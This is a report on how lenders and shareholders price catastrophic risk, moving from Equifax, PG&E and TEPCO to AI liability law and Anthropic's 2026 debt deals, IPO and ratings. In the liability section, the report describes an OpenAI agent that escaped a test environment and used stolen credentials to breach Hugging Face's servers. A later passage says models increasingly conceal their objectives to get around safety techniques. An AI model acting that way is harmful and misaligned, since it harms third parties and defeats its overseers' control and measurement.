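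Equifax's lenders had even less to fear. Attackers obtained the personal data of more than 145 million US consumers in 2017. In May 2019 the rating agency Moody's changed the outlook for the company's rating from stable to negative. MeriTalk reports that Moody's cited a $690 million charge for lawsuits and fines but left the rating itself at Baa1, equivalent to BBB+. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Moody's Downgrading of Equifax Is a Message to Boards*, Moody's also expected free cash flow, the money left after running costs and investment, to be less than half its level before the breach.

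Moody's lowered its outlook on Equifax well over a year after the breach, once the costs had shown up in the accounts. A Moody's spokesperson quoted in PYMNTS's *Moody’s Lowers Equifax Rating After Cyberattack* said it was the first time Moody's had named cyber risk as a factor in an outlook change, so lenders can't have got a warning about Equifax's security from Moody's outlooks before the breach.

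### PG&E was liable without proof of negligence

Fires in October 2017 and the Camp Fire of November 2018, the deadliest in California's history, left the utility PG&E facing possible liabilities of more than $30 billion. It had about $18.6 billion of long-term debt and $430 million in cash. Reuters' *PG&E prepares bankruptcy filing after California wildfires* lists a state rule called inverse condemnation among the company's reasons for filing for bankruptcy. Under this rule, a utility must pay for the damage from a wildfire that its equipment starts, even if the utility was not negligent.

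S&P cut PG&E's rating five grades, from BBB- to B, on 7 January 2019. Bloomberg's *PG&E stock, bonds plunge anew as S&P cuts its credit rating* (2019) reported that PG&E notes due the following year were yielding more than 9.9%, compared with an average of 7.5% for debt rated B. The same day, an analyst at Fitch, a third rating agency, said PG&E's situation had not become meaningfully worse since November, because investigators had not clearly blamed its equipment. A week later the company announced it would file for bankruptcy, and Moody's lowered its rating to Caa3, near the bottom of the scale, as Axios (2019) reported.

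The downgrades also meant that PG&E had to post cash collateral, which its power contracts required once two agencies had rated it speculative grade. Moody's soon followed S&P, and BloombergQuint's *PG&E Faces a Crisis of Confidence Crisis From Wall Street* put the requirement at up to $800 million, almost twice the cash PG&E had held in September. If lenders tied similar terms to an AI safety rating, a poor rating could itself help cause a default.

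In September 2018, two months before the Camp Fire, the index company MSCI lowered PG&E's ESG rating from BBB to BB because of possible liabilities from the 2017 fires, as MSCI's *Wildfire Engulf PG&E Corporation* recounts. Moody's and Fitch began cutting PG&E's credit ratings in November. But MSCI's warning was a response to fires that had already happened, and an AI developer's lenders might not get a first, survivable accident to learn from.

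PG&E left bankruptcy in 2020. Its bondholders kept their bonds or received replacements, while individual fire victims were promised $13.5 billion, half of it in PG&E shares. Bondholders who had sold in the panic lost money, but the law's main effect came earlier, when it made bondholders fear losses. If victims had needed to prove negligence for each fire, lenders would have had less reason to demand 9.9%.

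### The state protected TEPCO's lenders

Japanese law was at least as strict with reactor operators. They must compensate victims without proof of fault and without limit, a rule few countries have adopted, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2019). On 31 March 2011, three weeks after the earthquake and tsunami that wrecked its Fukushima Daiichi plant, TEPCO had assets of ¥14.8 trillion and debts of ¥13.2 trillion, which left ¥1.6 trillion for shareholders. The compensation came to more than ¥7.9 trillion, according to Nagato's *Tax Losses and Excessive Risk Taking Under Limited Liability*.

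If TEPCO had gone bankrupt and its assets had sold for their full book value, its bondholders would have recovered all ¥4.4 trillion they were owed, because the law put them first in line. That would have left ¥10.4 trillion to cover the ¥16.7 trillion owed to banks, other creditors and accident victims, who would each have received about 62% of what they were owed. Victims would have lost about ¥3 trillion, and the banks and other creditors about ¥3.3 trillion.

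The government instead rescued TEPCO. In August 2011 it set up a fund to give the company money for compensation. TEPCO has no legal duty to repay this money, but it and other reactor operators pay yearly contributions. Lenders kept their claims in full. Existing shareholders kept their shares, but the fund bought ¥1 trillion of new ones in 2012 and became the majority owner. A Japanese citizens' group argues in *CNIC's Why wasn’t TEPCO bankrupted?* that the public took on the burden in place of investors. By December 2025 the fund had given TEPCO about ¥11.5 trillion, according to Japan IR (2025).

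Since the state would decide who lost money, the price of TEPCO's credit default swaps depended on politics. *Earthquake increases risk perceptions on Japanese corporates* reports that it rose from 40 basis points on the day of the earthquake to 298 within days. At the end of May, S&P cut TEPCO's rating from BBB to B+, saying that politicians increasingly wanted banks to share the cost, according to International Business Times' *S&P cuts Tepco's credit rating to junk*. The swap price then reached 913.5 basis points, which implied a 53% chance of default by 2016. The Japan Times (2011) compared that with S&P's records, in which about 19% of B-rated companies had defaulted within five years.

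The Japan Times (2011) reported that the price rose by a record 271.9 basis points in one week in September, after a minister said banks should write off some of their loans. It peaked at 1,762 in October. By February 2015, with the rescue in place and fuel costs falling, it was down to 140 (The Japan Times, 2015). An analyst at BNP Paribas later recommended TEPCO's bonds "for the simple reason that the government is backing it up", BloombergNEF reported.

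Investors who expect a rescue have less reason to charge for risk. A government might well rescue an AI developer it considered vital to the economy or national security, and the developer's spread would then understate the risk of an accident.

A careless company's disaster may also raise borrowing costs for careful companies in the same industry. The Japan Times (2012) reported that Tohoku Electric, another utility with reactors, borrowed at a spread of 9 basis points in January 2011 and 55 in March 2012. Lenders had reason to worry about the reactor shutdowns across the country as well as about accidents. If an AI accident led governments to restrict every developer's systems, a good safety rating would only partly protect the developer that held it.

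### What limited liability keeps out of the price

TEPCO's compensation bill was about five times its shareholders' stake. BP's bill was large, but BP could pay it, so its investors bore all of it except the part offset by tax relief. A large enough AI accident would be more like TEPCO's. Suppose a developer's shares and debt are worth a total of $1.5 trillion, and it causes $5 trillion of harm. Its investors can lose at most $1.5 trillion, or 30% of the harm. The other $3.5 trillion, or 70%, can't be reflected in the price of its securities, however much investors know about its safety. The unpriced portion is larger if courts award less than the full damage or the state protects lenders.

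This affects which precautions are worth the money to investors. Say the accident has a 0.1% chance of happening each year, and a $1 billion yearly testing programme would halve that chance. The programme prevents $2.5 billion of expected harm a year but saves investors only $750 million, so they would rather do without it. A precaution that reduced the harm from $5 trillion to $2 trillion would save them nothing, since either amount would wipe them out.

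Some legal scholars would make shareholders personally liable for the harm a company does to people who never agreed to deal with it. Nagato thinks this is impractical for a listed company, because someone would have to track the wealth of many small shareholders and collect from each. Governments can also require a company to hold insurance or other security. Japan does this for reactors, but the required minimum was only ¥120 billion per site.

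### What an AI developer would have to pay in December 2026

No rule like inverse condemnation applies to AI developers in general. Someone who sues a developer for negligence has to prove that it failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. That is difficult when experts disagree about what reasonable care involves, or when a criminal misused the system. Product liability can make a company pay for harm caused by a defective product without proof of carelessness, but US courts have not settled when software counts as a product. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. Individuals can claim under it for injury, damaged property and lost data, but businesses can't.

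Newer AI laws mostly punish developers for breaking safety and disclosure rules. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, has similar requirements. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and the European Commission gained the power to fine them in August 2026. The table compares the largest penalties with the revenue of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. That revenue was roughly $13 billion in 2025 and has grown since.

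| Law | Largest penalty | Share of $13 billion in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 0.008% |
| RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 0.008% to 0.02% |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | 3%, or $390 million |

The maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million, which OpenAI took in about every 40 minutes in 2025. The law's fullest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so one maximum fine would take less than 0.2% of revenue from even the smallest of them. The European fine of $390 million is large enough for shareholders to notice, but it is well below the charge that led to a negative outlook, but no downgrade, for Equifax, a much smaller company. None of these fines goes to victims. The laws may matter more to a lender as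 a source of evidence, since a developer that ignored its own published safety plan would be easier to sue for negligence.

A lawsuit that California filed against OpenAI on 16 November 2026 could cost the company more. The suit concerns an incident in July, when an OpenAI agent (an AI system that carries out tasks on its own) escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment. It used stolen credentials and an unknown software flaw to get into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, calls OpenAI a public nuisance and wants a court to make it change its practices and give up any profits from them. Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026) reports that the state is also seeking civil penalties.

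California alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and then gave investigators little beyond public material (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it has since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

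The possible penalties depend on how a court counts violations. California's Unfair Competition Law allows up to $2,500 per violation, so the total could be up to $200,000 if the court counts each of 80 incidents, or up to $2.5 billion if it counts each of a million misled customers. The nuisance claim could matter more to investors in the long run because it rests largely on the danger to the public. If it succeeds, a developer could lose money for taking a risk before that risk causes a catastrophe, and lenders would have a reason to look at safety ratings now.

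The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, is further from imposing any cost. It confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over dangers to consumers (Associated Press, *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers*, 2026). Two weeks later it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI for documents on safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice, but it can obtain an order and seek penalties if the company breaks it.

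### Making developers pay for one another's accidents

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that when a developer can't pay all the damages it owes, the other leading developers should cover the rest. Each would pay in proportion to its riskiness, which a formula would estimate from measures such as computing power, model size and revenue. The proposal is based on the state guaranty associations through which US insurers pay the claims of a failed competitor.

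Suppose five developers are each worth $1 trillion, and each has a 0.1% yearly chance of causing $5 trillion of harm. Under ordinary liability, each developer's investors would expect to lose $1 billion a year to its own accidents, while the expected harm from those accidents would be $5 billion a year. Under shared liability, an accident at any of the five would cost every developer $1 trillion. Each developer's investors would then expect to lose $5 billion a year, and the five groups together would bear the full $25 billion of expected harm.

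The incentives change less than one might expect from those totals. A developer that halves its own risk saves its investors $500 million a year under either system. Under shared liability, it also saves the investors in each of its four rivals $500 million, so the rivals have a reason to press for the improvement or help pay for it. Friedman expects them to audit one another and share safety tools. But every developer's spread would rise, and the gap between a safe developer's spread and an unsafe one's would not widen. The proposed formula wouldn't help much either, because it uses computing power and revenue, which measure a developer's size better than its care. A safety rating could be one of the formula's inputs.

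Friedman considers the objection that developers will take more risks if their rivals share the bill. The simplest answer is to make rivals pay only after the responsible developer has spent everything it has, so that its own investors lose as much as they would without the sharing. Friedman admits this could destroy a company on the verge of a safety breakthrough, or pass its staff and technology to less scrupulous owners. Making rivals pay sooner would avoid that but bring back some of the temptation to take risks, which Friedman would counter by treating the rivals' payments as loans.

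Competition law is another obstacle, since the scheme encourages rivals to make agreements. Friedman thinks genuine safety agreements would probably be lawful but suggests an explicit exemption to remove doubt. The scheme also depends on courts finding the first developer liable, which is far from certain under current negligence law, and it can't cover harm larger than the whole industry's resources.

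Japan already shares some of the cost of Fukushima in this way. CNIC expects reactor operators to pay ¥3.7 trillion of the compensation through their contributions to the rescue fund. But the government imposed those contributions after the accident, too late to give other utilities a financial reason to check TEPCO's sea defences.

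## Anthropic's debt and share sale in 2026

Lenders financed Anthropic's computer chips in June and October 2026, and in November the company listed on the Nasdaq stock exchange in the largest initial public offering (IPO) on record. In its prospectus, the document a company must publish before selling shares to the public, Anthropic warned that advanced AI might threaten humanity. If investors charge AI developers for exposure to catastrophic risk, the prices of Anthropic's debt and shares should reflect that charge.

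### Two interest rates on one chip deal

The June deal raised about $35 billion for chips that Google and the chipmaker Broadcom had developed together. Broadcom guaranteed most of the debt. The remaining $4.4 billion or so was junior debt, which is repaid only after the senior debt, and it depended on Anthropic's own credit. Xu's Chinese-language report on Anthropic's credit rating gives an interest rate of 5.75% for the senior part and a yield of about 8.5% for the junior part. The gap is about 275 basis points, or about $121 million a year on $4.4 billion.

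Most of the gap between the two parts' interest rates probably comes from the difference between Broadcom's credit and Anthropic's, rather than from the risk of a ruinous AI accident. Both parts paid for the same chips, but if Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom pays the senior lenders, so their interest rate mainly reflects Broadcom's credit. Rating agencies put Broadcom in the A range, while Anthropic's first rating was BB+. In Amato and Remolona's figures for 1997 to 2003, A-rated bonds paid an average spread of 103 basis points and BB-rated bonds 365, a gap of 262. Those averages are old, but they show that such a difference in ratings could easily produce a gap of 275 basis points without any risk of an AI accident.

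Even without the guarantee, seniority would make expected losses differ between the senior and junior debt. If the borrower defaulted and the chips sold for $20 billion, the senior lenders, who are owed $30.6 billion, would take all of it and lose about 35% of their money, while the junior lenders would lose everything. If both face the same 2% chance of default each year, the expected yearly loss is 69 basis points on the senior debt and 200 on the junior debt, a gap of 131 basis points.

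The gap between the junior and senior rates could also leave out some accident risk. A severe accident might lead governments to restrict AI across the industry, which would cut demand for Broadcom's chips and weaken its guarantee. Senior lenders who worried about this would ask for more interest, and subtracting their rate from the junior rate would remove that extra interest from the gap.

Bargaining alone moved the interest rate on the junior debt by as much as a plausible charge for safety risk. Semafor reported that the two sides discussed 8.75% to 9% before settling on about 8.5%, a difference of 25 to 50 basis points. A 0.5% yearly chance of ruin, with lenders recovering 40%, would add 30 basis points. To detect a charge that small, an analyst would need to compare loans with the same seniority, length and guarantee, made to developers with similar finances but different safety ratings.

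The guarantee also gives Broadcom a financial reason to care about Anthropic's safety. After the June and October deals, Broadcom was backing about $73 billion of debt. If its guarantee covered all of that, a 0.5% yearly chance of ruin with 40% recovery would give Broadcom an expected loss of about $220 million a year. It could recover that money through the price of its chips, and a study of bond spreads would then miss it. Guarantees can also fail when many borrowers get into trouble together. Semafor notes that the bond insurers Ambac and MBIA had guaranteed more than $1 trillion of debt before the 2008 financial crisis, and that when agencies downgraded the insurers, every bond they had insured lost its rating too.

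### Lenders wanted more in October

Four months later, Wall Street banks completed a similar but larger deal, under which Anthropic leases Google chips. Wallstreetcn (2026), a Chinese financial news service, summarised the terms from reports in the *Financial Times* and elsewhere.

| | June | October |
|---|---|---|
| Total | About $35 billion | About $63 billion |
| Senior debt, backed by Broadcom | About $31 billion at 5.75% | More than $42 billion |
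| Junior debt, resting on Anthropic's credit | About $4.4 billion at about 8.5% | $18 billion, of which Blackstone's funds took $9 billion at more than 10% |
| Rating from the agency KBRA | BB+, stable outlook | BB+, positive outlook |

The junior yield rose by at least 150 basis points, which would add $270 million a year if it applied to all $18 billion. Yet KBRA had become slightly more optimistic about Anthropic. The most likely reason for the higher yield is that the banks had to find buyers for about four times as much junior debt when investors were already worried about how much AI companies were borrowing. A second agency, Morningstar DBRS, rated the October junior debt BB, one step below KBRA's grade.

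Blackstone, the investment firm that anchored the October deal, had been telling its partners that Anthropic would have an investment-grade rating by the end of the year. After guidance from the main rating agencies, it said a rating in the BB range or above was more likely. *Anthropic-Schulden* (Seyfferth, 2026) cites a late-November *Wall Street Journal* report that Wall Street also expected a speculative grade. Many insurers and pension funds are allowed to hold little or no speculative-grade debt, so a company rated just below investment grade has fewer potential lenders.

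### What KBRA knew when it rated Anthropic

KBRA (Kroll Bond Rating Agency) is smaller than Moody's, S&P and Fitch. It gave Anthropic the BB+ in June, but the rating became public only in October, when the *Financial Times* obtained the documents. EconoTimes' *FT Reports Anthropic's BB+ Rating* (2026) states that Anthropic supplied its revenue, its adjusted operating income, its annualised revenue for the first quarter and its own forecast for the second. Anthropic did not supply free cash flow or EBITDA (earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation). KBRA estimated both and used a "risk score" instead of a full financial model.

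Xu reports that Anthropic's second-quarter revenue was $11.5 billion, above its forecast of $10.9 billion. The lack of cash flow figures was a bigger problem for KBRA, because Anthropic's reported earnings were a poor guide to its cash flow. Its prospectus showed a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026 on revenue of $16.3 billion. But Kevin Paffrath, a financial YouTuber quoted by Wallstreetcn, read the same accounts as showing positive free cash flow of about $3.5 billion. If Paffrath is right, most of that loss involved no cash leaving the company. KBRA also lacked the detailed terms of the convertible notes (debt that lenders can exchange for shares) that Anthropic was considering issuing to pay for chips leased from Broadcom. The notes could have totaled $42 billion, almost ten times as much as the junior debt that KBRA was rating.

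Press accounts of the rating do not mention safety, but that is weak evidence that KBRA ignored it. Financial journalists wrote the accounts from documents that KBRA had not published, and a risk score can cover accidents or lawsuits under a heading such as legal risk or management. KBRA declined to comment on the October financing.

The risk score is more promising for the proposal to price AI safety than a full financial model would have been. To model cash flows, analysts need the probability and financial cost of each hazard, and a safety rating provides neither. With a score, analysts can use judgement to raise or lower a grade, so KBRA could add a safety rating to it without first estimating the yearly chance of a ruinous accident.

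### The warnings in the prospectus

Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October. In *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, Ortutay (2026) counted 93 pages of risk factors out of 335. SpaceX, the rocket company that also develops AI, had devoted 38 pages to risk factors in its own prospectus.

Anthropic warned that without adequate safeguards advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that autonomous systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". Three of its other warnings are directly relevant to the price of its debt and shares.

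Anthropic told investors that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", might have the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident (quoted in Nolan, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026). It added that insurers might also lack the expertise (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026). Because their liability is limited, Anthropic's investors would bear uninsured losses only up to the amount they invested, and the victims would bear the rest.

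Anthropic said that even if its own models do no harm, "a significant safety incident involving any frontier AI" could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation. Such an accident could also reduce what lenders recover if Anthropic defaulted. Lenders might get back 70% of their money if Anthropic alone failed, because its rivals could still use its chips, but only 20% if regulators restricted the whole industry, because few companies might want to buy the chips. At a 0.5% yearly chance of default, the expected loss would be 15 basis points a year in the first case and 40 in the second.

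Anthropic's models write much of its code and increasingly carry out its safety research. The company said the models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, for example by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well they behave "may decline as a result". A safety rating based on similar tests would have the same weakness and could become less reliable as the models become more dangerous.

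None of these warnings includes a probability or a sum of money that a lender could put into the spread formula. Their length is also a poor measure of danger, since a company that leaves out a risk gives investors grounds to sue if the risk comes true. But Anthropic also warns that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation", in a passage of the prospectus quoted in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026).

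Chakravorti, a business-school dean at Tufts University, objects that the prospectus covers harm to others only when it might also hurt Anthropic. With the charity Oxfam, Chakravorti has compiled a register of 103 AI risks that records who was harmed in each case. They include people wrongly flagged by a Dutch fraud-detection algorithm and Kenyan workers who labelled traumatic material. The prospectus mentions people's overreliance on AI once and never mentions their loss of skills. Chakravorti wants Anthropic to file a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", about harm to everyone else. Plaintiffs and lawmakers could use the statement, and investors could better judge which harms Anthropic might one day have to pay for, though the statement would not itself make the company pay.

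Anthropic also warned in the prospectus that delaying or withholding a model for more testing could hurt its competitive position and customer relationships. It has already lost business by refusing some uses of its technology. In February, after Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the models. The Department of War also labelled the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeal panel upheld the label in September. An investor who cared only about money could therefore see Anthropic's caution as protection against an accident, a threat to revenue, or both.

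### Lenders worry more about $900.9 billion of commitments

Lenders can assess Anthropic's spending commitments more easily than the chance of an accident. Its prospectus disclosed $900.9 billion of committed infrastructure spending, against revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). At the third-quarter pace of $16.8 billion, Anthropic would need more than 13 years of revenue to cover the commitments, with nothing left for wages or other costs. However, the payments are spread over many years, and revenue rose by almost half between the second and third quarters.

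Paffrath estimated how long Anthropic's profits would take to cover its commitments of about $800 billion. After subtracting the company's cash and investments and an expected $100 billion from the share sale, Paffrath was left with $569 billion. With revenue of $80 billion a year and a net profit margin of 40%, Anthropic would earn $32 billion a year and need nearly 18 years to cover that amount. Doubling revenue would shorten this to about nine years, while a 20% margin on the original revenue would lengthen it to nearly 36.

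Business failure could easily matter more to lenders than an accident. The junior debt from the two deals comes to $22.4 billion. If junior lenders recover 40%, a 5% yearly chance that Anthropic fails to meet its commitments gives them an expected loss of $672 million a year, compared with $67 million for a 0.5% chance of a ruinous accident. Both probabilities are illustrative, but lenders can at least check the first against contracts and quarterly accounts.

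Anthropic must meet these commitments even if it delays a new model for safety reasons, so a long delay reduces its revenue without reducing what it owes. A lender who doubts that Anthropic can meet its payments might charge it more interest during such a delay. That would penalise the behaviour a safety rating is supposed to reward, unless the lender thinks the delay lowers the chance of an accident enough to offset the lost revenue.

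Investors reacted quickly to news about the credit rating. On Friday 30 October the *Financial Times* reported Blackstone's lower expectations, and the Nasdaq 100 index of large companies ended the day down 3.5%. Paffrath blamed the report, but it can account for only part of the fall, because share prices had dropped sharply before it appeared, after results from Amazon and Intel unsettled investors.

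### The first days of share trading

Anthropic sold its shares at $83, above the $70 to $78 range it had first offered (Reuters, *Wall St slides as Anthropic's debut fails to revive AI trade optimism*, 2026). The company and its co-founders raised $119.5 billion, including money from extra shares that the banks sold and from a private sale (Dina, *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn*, 2026). Reuters calculated that at $91.24 a share the company was still worth about 40 times its sales over the previous 12 months (*Anthropic’s post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade*, 2026). Investors who bought at these prices had access to 93 pages of warnings. They may have judged a catastrophe very unlikely, or expected profits large enough to make up for the risk, and the high share price doesn't show which.

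The table shows some of the first closing prices. The figures come from two 2026 EconoTimes articles, *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* and *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday*, and from Jeong (2026), a Korean-language market report. The closes marked "about" are calculated from the reported percentage changes.

| Date | Close | Change on the day | Nasdaq Composite index |
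|---|---|---|---|
| 19 November | $97.17 | +17% from the IPO price | −2.3% |
| 25 November | About $82.80 | – | – |
| 27 November | About $91.90 | +10.98% | +2.31% |
| 30 November | $106.45 | +15.86% | +1.45% |

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend). He said no particular incident had prompted the decision (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). The shares had their best day so far, and the company's market value rose by $190 billion. According to Jeong, one interpretation in the market was that stricter safety measures had increased trust in the company.

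Several other things could explain the rise that day, but if the delay did cause it, this would be the clearest evidence yet that shareholders reward safety. JRJ's Chinese-language report (2026) said the shares had risen 8.85% within 15 minutes of the New York market opening. It did not mention the delay, and instead cited rumours that November revenue had beaten expectations and an analyst's forecast that annualised revenue would grow about 10% in the month, from $81 billion. Jeong also mentions bargain-hunting, since the shares had fallen below $83 the week before. Other AI-related shares rose too, with Alphabet up 7.4% and the memory-chip maker Micron up 6.7%.

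Anthropic had already disclosed in its prospectus that it had put off training a new model for more than a month while it improved its defences against theft. If this was the same delay, investors learned on 30 November only that it would last longer and had wider aims.

Amodei's essay also called for mandatory testing of AI models and for blocking the training of models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety. Such laws would slow Anthropic's rivals too. Investors who thought the laws had become more likely might have bought the shares because they expected weaker competition, whatever they thought about accidents.

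Anthropic's shares had only five daily changes before 30 November, too few to establish statistically whether that day's rise was more than chance. The usual method compares a day's change with the normal size of daily changes. The shares fell by about 15% in total over the four sessions from 20 to 25 November, even though they rose on the last of them, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). They then gained 11% on 27 November without any announcement of a delay. The standard deviation of the five changes was therefore at least 7%, even if the losses were spread evenly over the first three days. With only five observations, a rise would have to be about 20% to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and the rise on 30 November was 15.86%.

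The falling market also makes the comparison harder. Investors were worried about returns on AI spending, the departure of Nvidia's chief executive and a possible rise in US interest rates, and the Nasdaq Composite lost 3.8% over November. The main index of chip companies fell 11.7%, according to TMTPost's Chinese-language market summary. To isolate the effect of news about Anthropic, an analyst has to subtract the change due to the market as a whole. The market accounts for 1.45 percentage points of the rise on 30 November if Anthropic's shares usually move in line with the Nasdaq, and about 4.4 points if they usually move three times as much. Five days of trading are too few to tell which is closer.

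The direct cost of the delay was also small compared with normal price swings. Six weeks of revenue at $81 billion a year is about $9.3 billion, or less than 1% of Anthropic's market value before the announcement. Even if investors had expected Anthropic to lose all of that revenue, the effect on the price would have been too small to distinguish from daily changes of 7%. The cost would be higher if the delay let a competitor take Anthropic's customers.

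EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026) reported that the shares were trading at about $120 by 3 December. They had risen by more than 60% from a low of $73.85 the week before, but Anthropic's models and safety record can hardly have changed as much. A longer price history would help, especially if it covered several safety announcements by different developers on days with little other news.

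### Other AI companies and the Allianz Trade test

According to Paffrath, SpaceX has investment-grade ratings from all three main agencies because it also earns money from rocket launches and from Starlink, its satellite internet service. A developer with several businesses can survive the failure of one, so SpaceX's better credit ratings do not imply that its AI is safer. OpenAI's bankers are also seeking an investment-grade rating. The company has indicated that it may list in 2027, and investors expect a valuation above $2 trillion.

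Meta and Oracle are older companies with long-established ratings and large debts. The credit insurer Allianz Trade studied eight companies, including these two and SpaceX, to see whether their spreads, the extra interest they paid lenders, were high enough for the risk. The eight companies' long-term debt had grown by 86% in the year to mid-2026. At the time of the study, their spreads were less than 100 basis points a year on five-year bonds and around 200 on ten-year bonds.

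Allianz Trade used Merton's model and two later variants, known together as structural models. They use a company's debts and the behaviour of its share price to estimate a distance to default, the number of standard deviations by which assets would have to fall before the company defaulted:

**distance to default ≈ ln(assets ÷ debt) ÷ (volatility × √years)**

The second model follows the firm KMV's method, which typically counts only part of a company's long-term debt and uses past defaults to convert the distance to default into a probability of default. The third, CreditGrades, treats the level of assets at which a company defaults as uncertain, so even a company that looks safe has some risk of defaulting soon.

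The models' results for debt reported on balance sheets agreed with market prices and credit ratings for most of the eight companies. Credit quality was broadly consistent with ratings from A to Aaa, Moody's top grade. Three companies looked weaker than their official ratings: Meta because of its high debt, and Oracle and SpaceX because of their volatile share prices.

When Allianz Trade added off-balance-sheet commitments, such as leases that have not yet begun, the implied credit quality fell by a notch or two and the average model spread rose sixfold. The market price of insuring the companies' debt had more than doubled over the previous year, so investors seemed to have noticed that credit risk had risen but underestimated by how much. The effect was still small in absolute terms, as counting leases worth 150% of reported debt added only about 10 basis points to the model spread.

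Even this much extra debt adds little to expected losses. For example, a company with assets of $1 trillion, debt of $68 billion and yearly volatility of 35% has a five-year distance to default of about 3.4 and a chance of default of about 0.03%. If commitments raise the debt to $170 billion, the distance falls to about 2.3 and the chance of default rises to about 1.2%, or 0.24% a year. At 40% recovery, the expected loss is still only 14 basis points a year.

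Anthropic wasn't listed at the time of the study, so there was no share price to put into the models. It is an extreme case of a company with large commitments but little debt on its balance sheet, with no such debt at the end of June and $900.9 billion of commitments by November. Its lenders charged far more than the 100 basis points that lenders to the established companies accepted, perhaps because Anthropic has a short record and little else to sell if its AI business fails.

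Structural models miss the risk of accidents that have never happened, because they estimate volatility from past changes in the share price. For the company in the example, before it adds any commitments, the model gives an expected loss of less than 1 basis point a year. If the company also has a 0.5% yearly chance of a ruinous accident, the correct figure is about 30 basis points. A market spread well above the model's estimate could therefore include a charge for accidents, but it could equally reflect the premium that lenders ask for bearing any default risk. Allianz Trade found no large gap between market spreads and model estimates for most of the eight companies.

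## Ratings of AI developers: credit, ESG and safety

Structural models can't price an accident that has never happened, so lenders who want to charge for that risk have to rely on judgement. Analysts already give AI developers credit ratings, safety ratings and ESG ratings, which cover environmental, social and governance risks to a company's value. In 2026 Anthropic received a speculative-grade credit rating, a "High" ESG risk rating and the best safety grade in its industry.

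### Where safety can enter a credit rating

To rate a company under S&P's published method, analysts grade its business on a six-step scale from "excellent" to "vulnerable", considering its industry, location and competitive position. They grade its finances on another six-step scale, mainly by comparing cash flow with debt. A table converts the two grades into a starting rating. For example, a company with a "fair" business and "modest" financial risk starts at BBB-. Analysts then adjust the rating for other factors, including liquidity, financial policy, and management and governance.

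Safety could affect either stage. A developer whose industry faced heavy restrictions might get a lower business grade. Weak control of its risks could lead to a poor assessment of its management, which can lower the rating by one or more steps. One step would move the company in the example from BBB- to BB+, below investment grade.

S&P also counts an ESG factor in a credit rating only if the factor can materially affect the borrower's ability to repay and analysts can see it with enough certainty. A lawsuit heading for a settlement qualifies, but most AI safety concerns, such as a catastrophe of unknown probability, probably don't. From 2021 to 2023, S&P published separate scores, from 1 to 5, for the influence of ESG factors on each credit rating. It stopped because it thought the written explanations in its reports were more useful.

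### Why Sustainalytics rated Anthropic "High" risk

Morningstar Sustainalytics sells ESG ratings to investors. Its risk rating estimates how much risk is left after a company's precautions:

**unmanaged risk = exposure − the part the company manages**

Scores from 30 to 40 count as High. If a company has 50 points of exposure and analysts credit it with managing 15 of those points, its score is 35, or High. If they credit it with managing 25, its score is 25, or Medium. A company in a dangerous business can therefore take more precautions than its rivals and still get a High rating.

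Lupu (2026), in *Sustainalytics*, names product governance, data privacy and cybersecurity, and business ethics as the main drivers of Anthropic's rating. Product governance is the closest to AI safety, since it covers harmful outputs and misuse. The safeguards Lupu lists under product governance include a board committee on safety and risk and a certificate under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI.

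Lupu says business ethics may matter more in the long run, and much of the concern is about conflicts of interest. Morningstar counts $819 billion of computing commitments, nearly $500 billion of them with companies that have AI ambitions of their own, such as Alphabet and Amazon. Some of Anthropic's competitors are also its investors. Shareholders could lose money from such a conflict even if no AI system harmed anyone, so a lender can't treat the High rating as a forecast of an accident.

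Lupu also found that Anthropic discloses a good deal about safety, privacy and cybersecurity but less about conflicts of interest, intellectual property and compliance. Sustainalytics may count some risks as unmanaged only because Anthropic has not disclosed how it manages them.

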